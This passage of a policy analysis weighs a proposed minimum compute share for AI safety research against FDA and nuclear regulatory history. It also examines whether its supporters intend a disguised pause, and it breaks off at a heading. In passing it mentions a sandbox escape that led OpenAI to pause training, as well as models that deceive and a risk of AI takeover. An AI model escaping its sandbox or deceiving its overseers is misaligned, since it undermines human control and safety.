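Innovation grew most among small companies with little experience of regulation. The percentage increase in new companies after device types moved from Class III makes the change look more dramatic than it was, because each device type had previously gained one new company every ten years. These results also come from only 12 device types.

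Rogers attributes the surprising fall in serious injuries to companies losing a legal defense. They had been able to defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules, and without that defense they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which supports this explanation because large companies can't easily escape a big damages award through bankruptcy. In a later round of deregulation, after companies had lost the defense, injuries did not change detectably.

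In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler questions the injury data. The FDA's database added reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many device types moved to Class I during this expansion. A comparison with earlier years may therefore reflect changes in who reported injuries rather than in how many people were hurt. The 2025 version of the study also measures serious events as a share of all reports and, where possible, per medical procedure, and reaches similar conclusions. These measures help if reporting only increased, but not if the new sources reported a different mix of serious and minor events for the two groups of devices.

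Fiedler accepts that classification can have large effects on patents and entry, and notes that comparisons between the United States and Europe support this. But he doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusually low-risk ones to reclassify.

The size of the effects is also unsettled. A Cato Institute account of the research (2023) reported that new entry rose tenfold after moves from Class III and by 200% after moves from Class II, and that procedure prices fell 40% after moves from Class III. The 2025 version instead emphasizes a 32% fall after moves from Class II. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported more hospitalizations after moves from Class III, though no change in deaths. The direction of the effect on innovation seems fairly secure, but the finding that lighter rules don't reduce safety needs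 more support.

### What carries over to a safety floor

The 1962 amendments held back each drug until its maker proved it safe and effective. A safety floor instead reserves a proportion of research for safety, and a developer that meets it can train and release any model it likes with its remaining compute.

Approval rules favor large companies more than a minimum safety share does. A $75 million approval would take half of a $150 million research budget, but only 0.5% of a $15 billion one. A 20% minimum safety share would take $30 million from the first company and $3 billion from the second, if neither already did any safety research. Drug companies responded to higher costs per product by concentrating on bigger markets. After the amendments, the average market in which an important new drug appeared accounted for 3.5% of all prescriptions, up from 1.8% before.

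Marc Law of the University of Vermont explains that regulation can raise the profits of established companies by keeping new ones out. A minimum safety share protects them less in this way, although compute accounting and audits also have fixed costs. Regulators could exempt small developers, but some might then avoid growing, like the French firms that stayed just below 50 employees.

A floor also doesn't distinguish dangerous research from harmless research. The developer decides which capability projects to cut, and it will probably choose the least profitable ones, whatever their risks. Peltzman thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same results as the FDA's detailed review. If he was right, the drug law was hardly more selective in practice than a floor would be. Unlike the drug law, though, a floor moves the resources it takes from capabilities into safety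 research, so it can reduce risk even if developers cut harmless projects.

The regulator's staffing would matter less for a minimum safety share if auditors checked compute records afterward. If the regulator instead had to approve each safety project before it counted toward the minimum, slow reviews could leave chips idle, and the minimum would start to resemble an approval rule.

The effect of a minimum safety share would be as hard to measure as that of the drug amendments. Developers not covered by the rule would be the natural comparison, as Britain was for drugs. But if they learn from the covered developers' models, they would slow down too, and the comparison would understate how much the rule slowed capabilities.

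The drug evidence overstates the likely slowdown because approval rules can take far more from research than a moderate safety floor would. Doubling the cost of each new drug reduces output as much as halving the research budget. For the AI developer with the 50/5/45 split, a safety floor would have to be 30% of all compute to halve capability compute, even if all the added safety compute came from capability research. FDA reviews alone also became 20 months longer, whereas a 15% floor causes a delay of about 1.3 months on Gan's clock.

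In another respect, the drug evidence understates the effect, because a better AI model helps its developer build the next one, while a new drug seldom helps its maker discover another. In Gan's model, a developer that would otherwise reach the endpoint in month 18 would be about 71% of the way there by then under the 15% floor. If better models didn't speed up research, it would be 89% of the way there. The delay is 1.3 months in both cases, because a developer whose models speed up research also makes up lost ground faster. But at any given date, it could be much further behind than drug companies' experience suggests.

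## What nuclear regulation shows about safety rules and cost

Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, US reactors became several times more expensive to build, while the government added many new safety requirements. Researchers broadly agree that the requirements raised costs, but disagree about how much.

### How costs and construction times rose

Studies of reactors usually compare overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if its builders finished it overnight and so paid no interest. In 2010 dollars, this cost rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pielke adds in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months.

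Reactor costs were already rising quickly before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, they increased by 190% across the 48 reactors started from 1967 onward and finished before the accident.

Safety requirements multiplied over the same years. Pielke reports that the number of federal guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The guides often applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant forced the regulator to revise its rules, and the revision affected 88 reactors that were being permitted, built or licensed. In 1975 a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama burned the cables of several backup safety systems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with new fire standards.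 After Three Mile Island, the NRC required builders to document in more detail that their work met safety standards.

Reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But they varied widely. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Of the reactors completed in 1986, Hope Creek cost three times as much per kilowatt as Catawba 2. All of these plants had the same federal regulator, so federal rules alone can't explain the differences.

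### How much of the increase came from safety rules

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. For one common reactor design, they attributed 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings.

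Both Pielke and the Institute for Progress cite this figure in discussing the cost of regulation, but it doesn't measure regulation's share, because builders need engineers and supervisors for many reasons. A 1988 government cost database attributed the rise in indirect costs to new safety rules, but also to construction that began before the engineering was ready, repeated rework and low morale. The rules caused some of these problems, so the costs can't be cleanly divided between regulation and other causes.

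Eash-Gates and colleagues did estimate a share for safety rules, but only for the containment building, the airtight shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute the increase to three causes:

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and checks that interfered with work on site | 30% |
| Workers getting less done for reasons that safety rules did not directly impose | 40% |
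| Research and development, mainly a new design with a thicker steel shell | 30% |

Falling labor productivity was the main reason the building became more expensive up to 1987. Over those 11 years, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete fell by 50%. The steepest drop came right after Three Mile Island, which suggests that new rules contributed. But interviews with workers showed that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

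The 30% attributed to safety interference probably understates the total cost of safety, because the new design also served safety goals. It's also a weak guide to the boom years. About 80% of the increase came after 1987, and the direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's total.

*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013; revised version published 2015) uses data from the United States and France. It estimates construction time and cost together, since delays make a plant more expensive. A 10% longer construction period raises the overnight cost by 11% in one of its two main models and by 20% in the other.

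In these models, the Three Mile Island accident lengthened US construction times by about 31% and had no significant effect in France. The added time would have raised US costs by 34% to 69%. This is far less than the 2.8-fold cost difference between plants finished before and after the accident, because the models also account for other factors, including trends over time and expected electricity demand.

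Expected demand strongly affected construction time, since a utility that doesn't expect to need a new plant soon has less reason to hurry. In the models, construction took about 1.2% longer for every 1% fall in the expected growth rate of demand, so halving the growth rate would more than double construction time. But weak demand and new rules arrived at around the same time, and the models may not separate their effects perfectly.

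Reactor costs rose much less in France than in the United States. French overnight costs rose from €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000, while US costs rose from €600 in 1972 to €8,500 in 1989. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel attribute much of the difference to standardization. A second reactor of the same model built by the same firm cost about 12% less. US builders used many designs, and experience with one did little to reduce the cost of another.

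### Whether rising costs were inevitable

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes the United States as an outlier in these data and concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Pielke gives these figures from the data, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt:

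| Country | Start of construction | Overnight cost |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Up to the late 1970s, after the first imported reactors | $1,300–2,400 |
| Japan | 1980s to 2004 | $2,200–5,700 |
| South Korea | 1972 | About $3,500 |
| South Korea | 1997 | $1,690 |
| South Korea | 2008–2013 | $1,762–2,061 |

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the data show rising costs almost everywhere from the 1970s onward. South Korea is the only exception, and its figures come from the country's own nuclear utility, without an independent audit. They also say that the French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and other expenses.

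Their main complaint is that overnight costs exclude interest, which grows with delay. If a builder spends evenly over the construction period and pays 10% interest a year, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 87% to one that takes twelve. A rule that slows construction can therefore cost much more than the extra work it requires, especially when interest rates are high, as they were in the United States around 1980.

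The criticism weakens the claim that other countries kept nuclear costs down, but not the finding that US costs rose unusually fast. South Korea is the best evidence that a country can regulate reactors without making each one more expensive, although no one independent has checked its cost figures. It also built a standard design repeatedly through a single utility, so its success doesn't show that lighter safety rules would have had the same effect elsewhere.

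### Ratcheting

Some safety requirements have no fixed end point. For about 50 years, the NRC has required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Companies must stay below a maximum dose and keep trying to reduce doses further (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

Ratcheting is the tendency of such a requirement to tighten whenever the industry can afford more. Suppose a company finds a way to build a reactor for $500 million less. Extra shielding that costs $400 million might have seemed unreasonable before, but now the company can pay for it and still spend less than it used to. If the regulator then requires the shielding, the company keeps only $100 million of its saving. Companies that expect this have less reason to look for savings.

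In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says that in practice ALARA forced companies to take increasingly strict measures. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a second rule, on a road with a 55-mile-per-hour limit, to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that the principle gives companies an incentive to maintain practices that protect workers and the public.

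None of the cost studies estimates how much ALARA added to the cost of a reactor. ALARA governs radiation doses, but many of the expensive changes of the 1970s concerned fire protection, quality checks and design. Regulators kept adding those requirements, often after an accident, and not necessarily because the industry could afford them.

### Whether a safety floor could ratchet

A percentage floor doesn't become stricter as budgets grow, at least not in the way ALARA can. Under a 15% floor, a developer with 100 units of compute must use 15 for safety research. If its compute doubles, it must use 30, but the amount left for everything else also doubles, from 85 to 170. The developer can use 85% of any increase for other work, and it knows exactly when it has met the requirement.

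A fixed percentage could still require more safety research than developers can usefully do. If a developer's compute grows tenfold, so does its required safety compute, even if the developer can't find enough researchers or worthwhile experiments. But if Cotton-Barratt is right that the need for safety work will peak later, the same percentage could become too low.

The bigger risk is that regulators raise the percentage, as AI Futures Project proposes if the floor works. Each increase would cause a longer delay than the last. The table shows this for the developer with the 50/5/45 split, using the simple formula for delay and assuming that customers keep their share and compute doubles every six months.

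| Increase in the floor | Cut in capability compute | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 15% | 20% | 1.9 months |
| 15% to 25% | 25% | 2.5 months |
| 25% to 35% | 33% | 3.5 months |
| 35% to 45% | 50% | 6.0 months |

Together, the four increases of ten percentage points each cause a delay of almost 14 months. If regulators raised the floor whenever developers' revenue grew, the floor would become a full ratchet. They could get a similar effect by narrowing the definition of safety research and leaving the percentage unchanged.

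Legislators could guard against this by fixing the percentage in law or by allowing increases only under stated conditions. Pielke suggests that nuclear regulators should have to find a substantial hazard before they change a plant's design during construction. A similar rule for AI could require a published finding that current safety research is inadequate, and give developers enough notice to order more compute. If the condition were too strict, though, the required percentage might stay low as more dangerous models arrived.

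### The US reforms of 2025 and 2026

Requirements can also loosen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC and told it to decide on reactor licenses within 18 months. The head of Constellation, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, said at the time that regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Nieh has since attributed the reforms to urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI data centers.

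In March 2026 the NRC adopted a new licensing route for advanced reactors that lets designers show that a reactor meets safety goals instead of following detailed instructions written for older types. Congress had asked for new procedures in 2019, so the change wasn't only a response to Trump's order. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that only two plants had won approval under the previous framework since 1989. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the final rule drops an ALARA requirement from the NRC's proposal.

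In July the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its radiation rules. It argued that the principle led to inconsistent enforcement and to spending without meaningful safety benefits, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The NRC would keep the current dose limits and the scientific model behind ALARA, which assumes that even small doses carry some risk. Trump had ordered the agency to reconsider the model, but it found too little evidence for a dose below which radiation is safe, as Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports.

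Several procedural changes followed in the autumn. Companies may now reuse test data from reactors they demonstrated in government programs. Contested hearings, which often took years, must finish within 6, 12 or 18 months depending on their complexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). In November the NRC also moved to narrow the work of its advisory committee on reactor safety.

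It's too early to know whether the reforms will make reactors cheaper, because no company has had time to build one under the new rules. Changing a single procedure may save very little. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC expects to save $16.1 million in total from the change to its advisory committee. That is about 0.05% of the $35 billion it cost to build the two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

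The NRC is also losing staff while it tries to work faster. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying the agency has lost its most experienced people and will replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. At the FDA, more staff meant faster reviews, so these cuts could make the new deadlines harder to meet.

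### What carries over to a safety floor

Nuclear rules were expensive partly because they changed plant designs during construction. A safety floor leaves the design of capability research to the developer. If regulators raised the floor halfway through a training run, the developer might have to delay experiments or find more chips, but it wouldn't have to undo completed training.

The increase in nuclear costs was also larger than the effect a moderate floor would have. Suppose safety rules really had made each reactor 2.8 times as expensive, so that a fixed budget bought 36% as many. To cut the 50/5/45 developer's capability compute by the same proportion, a floor would have to be about 37% of all compute, with none of the extra safety compute taken from serving customers. By the simple formula, even that floor would delay capabilities by about nine months, because growing compute would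 make up the loss, whereas utilities had no comparable way to recover.

Safety research may have made reactors more expensive. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a 10% larger stock of nuclear patents was associated with about 14% higher costs, and they suggest that safety requirements drove much of the innovation. A floor could similarly add costs beyond the implicit tax if the research it funded led regulators to require expensive new precautions in AI models.

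The effect of nuclear rules is hard to isolate because so much else discouraged construction at the same time. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and interest rates were high. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* adds that rising electricity prices in the mid-1970s brought more scrutiny of what utilities spent on new plants. Blaming regulation for the whole decline would therefore overestimate its effect. For AI, people are more likely to underestimate the effect of regulation, because rapid growth in compute can hide a slowdown.

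### The nuclear case as an argument about AI

Opponents of AI rules can cite the history of nuclear regulation as a warning. Each new safety requirement had a plausible purpose, but together they helped make a useful technology too expensive to build. The United States then went three decades without building a nuclear plant. If AI rules followed the same course, a modest minimum safety share could be the first of many requirements, and the public would lose the benefits of better models even though no one had decided to give them up.

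Supporters of safety rules can reply that accidents also stopped construction. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus writes that delays and costs soared after Three Mile Island and that the United States stopped building plants as a result. Many of the new rules were a response to the accident, so preventing it might have prevented them too. Japan is an even better example for supporters, because it built reactors in about four years on average at fairly stable cost, and construction still essentially stopped after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

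The same could happen in AI. A sandbox escape was enough for OpenAI to pause some of its training, and a more serious accident could lead governments to stop training for much longer. Suppose such a halt would last two years. A 15% floor that delayed capabilities by 1.3 months would then save time on average if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than about 5 percentage points.

Accidents don't fully explain the nuclear decline either. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of US project cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The accident also happened after the number of federal guides had grown almost sevenfold, so more rules were not enough to prevent it. A safety floor would protect the AI industry from a similar setback only if the research it paid for made accidents less likely.

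## How a floor differs from a cap and a pause, and what supporters intend

Some opponents of safety floors suspect that supporters secretly want AI development to stall the way US nuclear construction did, when utilities stopped building new plants for decades although no law required them to. Judging that suspicion requires knowing how a floor differs from a capability cap, a release delay or a pause, and what supporters have written about their aims.

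### Four questions about any rule

The rules differ in what they restrict, whether capability research may continue, whether the restriction ends, and whether a developer can relax it by getting more compute. The last column of the table shows whether doubling a developer's compute would relax each rule.

| Rule | What it restricts | May capability research continue? | Does the restriction end? | Most compute that capability research can use as the total grows from 100 to 200 units |
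|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% safety floor | Smallest share for safety research | Yes | Not unless someone repeals it | 85, then 170 |
| 15% capability cap | Largest share for capability research | Yes, up to the limit | Not unless someone repeals it | 15, then 30 |
| Capability cap of 15 units | Largest amount for capability research | Yes, up to the limit | Not unless someone repeals it | 15, then 15 |
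| Six-month release delay | When customers get a finished model | Yes | Yes, separately for each model | 100, then 200 |
| Pause | Training and developing more capable models | No | Yes, on a set date or when a condition is met | 0, then 0 |

A cap on the amount of compute becomes much stricter over time than a cap on the share, even if both start at the same level. Neither stops progress completely, because researchers can still find better methods with the compute they have.

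A release delay doesn't restrict the developer's internal research, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier, seems to have had a release delay in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

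A pause need not take anything away from the public. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

Some proposals fit none of these types. AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies automate their research only with models at least nine months old. Companies could still train new models and sell them immediately, so the public might use a model for months before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

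### Hard cases

A 5% floor changes nothing at first for a developer that already gives safety 6% of its compute. Until the safety share falls below 5%, the floor takes no compute from capability research, so it can't be a pause or even a slowdown. It may matter later as the developer grows. If the developer's compute doubles from 100 to 200 units while its safety research stays at 6 units, the safety share falls to 3%, and the floor then requires 10 units.

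An 85% floor on non-capability compute is equivalent to a 15% cap on capability compute, since all compute is one or the other. Calling the rule a safety floor would be inaccurate because it doesn't require any safety research. A developer could comply by giving the freed compute to customers or leaving its chips idle.

Several minimums can also add up to a cap:

**Largest possible capability share = 100% − the sum of all minimum shares**

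A 25% safety floor alone leaves up to 75% for capability research. If a second rule reserves 45% for customers, the maximum falls to 30%. AI Futures Project's example gives 70% to customers and 25% to safety, which leaves 5%. For the developer with the 50/5/45 split, that allocation would cut capability research by 90%, from 50% to 5%, and delay the endpoint by about 15 months on Gan's clock.

A 100% minimum share for customers would leave nothing for capability research, and AI Futures Project says this amounts to a pause. Some progress could still happen. Companies might generate training data in advance and use it when the rule ended, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

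A floor that takes all its compute from customers doesn't slow capabilities. Capability research keeps its share, so no capability arrives later, and some might arrive earlier if the safety research also improves capabilities. It is still a real safety floor, and customers have good reason to object to it.

A floor that rises as models become more capable is the hardest kind to distinguish from a cap or a pause. AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. Suppose total compute doubles every six months and serving customers always takes 45% of it. If the floor rose from 5% to 30% after six months and to 42.5% after a year, capability research would have the same amount of compute as at the start, while safety research would have 34 times as much. If the floor then reached 55%, capability research would have to stop because no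 compute would be left for it.

Such a rule can therefore start as a mild floor, become a cap on the amount of capability compute, and end as a pause. Which of these it is at any time depends on the percentage, the customer minimum and the growth of compute. Anyone can work this out in advance if the law sets out the whole schedule, but not if a regulator chooses each increase.

### When a floor would be a disguised pause

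A rule that lets capability research continue is not strictly a pause, so the accusation usually has to mean a disguised slowdown. It would be fair only if three things were true:

1. Slowing capabilities is the floor's main effect.
2. The people who propose it intend it to slow capabilities.
3. They conceal that intention.

A floor that meets only the first condition is a safety measure that is badly designed or has side effects its designers did not foresee. One that meets only the first two is an open attempt to slow AI, and people can oppose it on its merits.

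Whether a floor mainly increases safety research or mainly slows capabilities depends on its size. With a 15% floor taken entirely from capability research, the developer with the 50/5/45 split triples its safety research, loses a fifth of its capability compute, and reaches the endpoint a little over a month late on Gan's clock. The increase in safety research is clearly the larger change. A 50% floor, also taken entirely from capability research, would cut capability compute by 90%, and it would be hard to describe the resulting delay as a side effect.

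Intention is harder to establish, but a useful test is whether a supporter would still want the floor if all the compute for it came from serving customers or from newly bought chips. Someone who wants more safety research should be satisfied, but someone who wants a slowdown would try to close this loophole, because it leaves the compute for capabilities research untouched.

One argument for the second view comes from *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which holds that safety progress takes time at each stage of development, even when AI systems do most of the alignment work. More chips can speed up many experiments, but they may not shorten the time people need to understand the results or agree on what to do about them. A person who accepts this could consistently support a floor that slows capabilities and reject one that doesn't.

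A proposal is a concealed slowdown only if its supporters want it to slow AI and hide that from the people they are trying to persuade. Showing that the proposal could slow AI, or that a supporter also favors a pause in some other setting, is not enough.

### AI Futures Project: slowing down on purpose

Dean and Larsen's plan would have companies disclose their compute use, subject to audit, and shift compute away from capability research. An auditor must be able to trace how workloads are connected, so the log for each research job would record who owns it, which code and datasets it uses, what other jobs it started, and whether an AI agent started it. For customer traffic, the log would record whether the company later trains on that traffic.

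Each published report would explain how the company made its estimate, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and give an error rate.

Dean and Larsen concede that these basic procedures aren't enough to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. External compute is one of the loopholes that worry them most. In an example from AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, an outside company generates training data with AI and sends it back to the developer. Dean and Larsen propose having companies declare that they aren't using such loopholes and adding further audits to the basic procedures.

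The disclosures would be useful even without the cap. Dean and Larsen argue that any policy that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as compute or labor, or impose a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. In either case, a company could cheat by hiding some of its compute and ignoring the rule there. Verified records would make this harder, and would let a company that slowed down voluntarily prove it to its competitors.

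The reallocation part is the cap, and the estimate of a one-year delay assumes a cap of 15%. The milder example gives most of the freed compute to customers and much less to safety research. This split makes sense as a way to slow capability research while companies keep earning revenue, but it would be a strange choice if the main purpose were to expand safety research.

The plan meets the first two conditions and clearly fails the third. Its subtitle is "a concrete proposal for pacing the frontier". Dean and Larsen say that a year's delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to adopt a more lasting policy. They add that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

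AI Futures Project's safety floor is a less obvious case because it would start so low. The group recommends a trial with a minimum of roughly 5–20% and expects direct benefits from it. A 5% floor would slow capabilities little or not at all. But the group's members all support a moderate trial so that institutions learn how to "pace aggressively in the future", even though they disagree about whether to slow AI sharply now. The trial floor therefore does not meet the first condition, at least at the low end, and partly meets the second. It does not meet the third because the group says what the trial is for.

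The group also chose percentages of compute because they are easier to apply equally than limits on risk, though cruder. Ideally, it would have outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and let the government limit it, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then advance quickly whenever they could show that doing so was safe. But risk estimates require judgment, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The group acknowledges that a constant share adds most of its time at relatively low capability levels, where the group thinks time is least valuable.

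Its long-term plan, AI 2040: Plan A, does include a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement in which the United States and China jointly audit their data centers and raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, then spend about ten years using models at that level to solve alignment and other problems.

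The plan also treats going too slowly as a danger, because the agreement could collapse, a country could make progress with hidden chips, and cheaper hardware could eventually let small groups train dangerous models. In Astral Codex Ten's scenario, the slow path includes a cure for cancer by 2035, which many people would consider fast.

Semafor's *View* reports that the group supports a temporary pause and quotes its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying, "We're not exactly de-growthers". Opponents may reasonably suspect that he would welcome a safety floor as a step toward a pause, but his support for a pause is public.

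### Calero's layered limits

Felipe Calero starts from a different position. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, he is unsure whether slowing AI is or ever will be desirable, but wants governments to have a good method ready. He recommends three limits for dealing with catastrophic risk or an intelligence explosion:

- A hard cap on the total compute that each company can use for research and development in a year.
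- A tax on research compute below the cap, at a rate that rises as the company approaches it. The tax starts above a minimum amount, so small developers pay nothing.
- A separate cap on the compute for any single training run.

Suppose the annual cap is 100 units and the tax begins at 60. A company that uses 50 units pays no tax. A company that uses 80 pays tax on the last 20, at a higher rate on the 80th unit than on the 61st. No company may use more than 100 units, whatever it is willing to pay.

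Calero prefers a cap where a small increase in capability could cause a catastrophe. Where harm grows gradually, as it might when society has to adapt to new technology, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and discourages the rest. The limit on training runs stops a company from putting its whole research allowance into one very large model. It also guards against cheating, because a large training run is harder to pass off as customer service than many small experiments are.

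Under Calero's scheme, companies could earn a higher research cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. Good safety research can therefore give a company permission to use more compute, whereas under a safety floor, more safety research leaves less compute for capabilities. The scheme would also give companies a commercial reason to do safety research that works, while a floor requires only that they use the compute for safety research.

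Calero prefers adjustable limits to a pause because nobody knows exactly when extra time will be most useful. But he says a pause could be better if harm would appear abruptly as capabilities rise, or if there would be no reliable warning signs. It could also be better if researchers would learn little more from models closer to the danger than from current ones, or if preparation would take so long that only a complete stop could provide enough time.

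A passage in Calero's paper comes close to describing a disguised strategy. He mentions an argument for introducing a weak slowdown early, because it would be "more politically palatable", and then tightening it if evidence calls for that. He immediately gives the opposing argument, that governments may use such powers even when they're the wrong tool. His limits meet the first two conditions, since he designs them to slow research, but he states that purpose in his paper's title.

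### Institute for Progress: only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. The government would step in only if research crossed a threshold, by encouraging companies to move people and compute into safety, protection against AI's effects, or wider use of existing models.

The institute says it isn't arguing that current automation justifies this approach. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to prepare guidelines in advance on how to divide resources between capability research and techniques for monitoring, controlling and aligning AI. These guidelines would be a plan for emergencies, and they are the closest the institute comes to proposing a safety floor.

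The institute thinks capabilities could improve much faster than they do today, even after a threshold. It argues that pacing "need not entail slowing innovation overall", because wider use of existing models has great value and safety may be necessary for rapid progress to last. This is plausible for innovation across the economy, but it doesn't mean the restricted research would go as fast as before, and the institute doesn't claim that it would.

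In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would accept only measures that target activities capable of serious, irreversible harm and that do little damage if the risks prove small. A permanent floor on all compute fits these criteria poorly, because it takes compute from harmless and dangerous capability research alike and begins before anyone has shown that the danger exists.

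The institute's proposal currently meets none of the three conditions. If research crossed a threshold, slowing the most dangerous research would become an intended effect, but that intention would be stated openly.

### Bengio and the call for one third

Bengio and his co-authors gave a different reason for devoting at least a third of research budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued in *Science* that companies were spending heavily on making AI more powerful and far too little on preventing harm, and cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Researchers still lacked reliable ways to oversee highly capable systems, understand how they work internally, make them robust in new situations, or test them for dangerous abilities.

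They proposed the figure to close this gap. They addressed it to public funders as well as companies, and a larger safety share in a university grant program wouldn't slow a frontier developer. Companies could also meet it with new money, or by hiring more safety researchers without cutting capability compute. If delay were the aim, one would expect the call to rule out these options, but it doesn't.

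On a fixed budget, though, a one-third share could slow capabilities considerably. For the developer with the 50/5/45 split, giving safety one third of all compute would delay capabilities by about five months on Gan's clock if the extra compute came from capability research. Some versions of the floor could therefore meet the first condition, even though the stated aim is more safety research.

An opponent could also cite Bengio's signature on the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The signature shows that he was willing to slow AI, but he gave it publicly, and he and his co-authors wrote in the *Science* article that governments must be ready to halt development if models show worrying capabilities. If they had meant the budget rule as a hidden pause, they would probably not have asked for the power to halt in the same article.

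### Amodei and the employees

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He also says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His three steps are outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on progress, and an attempt at global coordination.

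Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. A moderate safety floor would provide much less time. By Gan's measure, even a 25% floor taken entirely from capability research causes a delay of about three months.

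Two months later, Amodei (2026) stated his position on stopping more explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The five principles he proposes for legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, but not a minimum safety share.

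thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this inadequate and wants a clearer answer on pauses. If Amodei objects mainly because China might continue, he should say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would oppose even that, his other arguments have to be sufficient by themselves. The question matters because "infeasible" and "undesirable" are different objections, and an international agreement could remove the first without affecting the second.

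*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks for less than Amodei does. It says society "may need the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not call for an immediate slowdown or a halt, and it sets no safety share. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

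Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, emphasizes common knowledge that coordination may be needed and hopes that companies will start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. A person can sign because they want a slowdown now or because they want the means to arrange one later. The connection with slowing is explicit in both cases, since the statement describes deliberate control of the pace of progress.

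### Supporters of a halt

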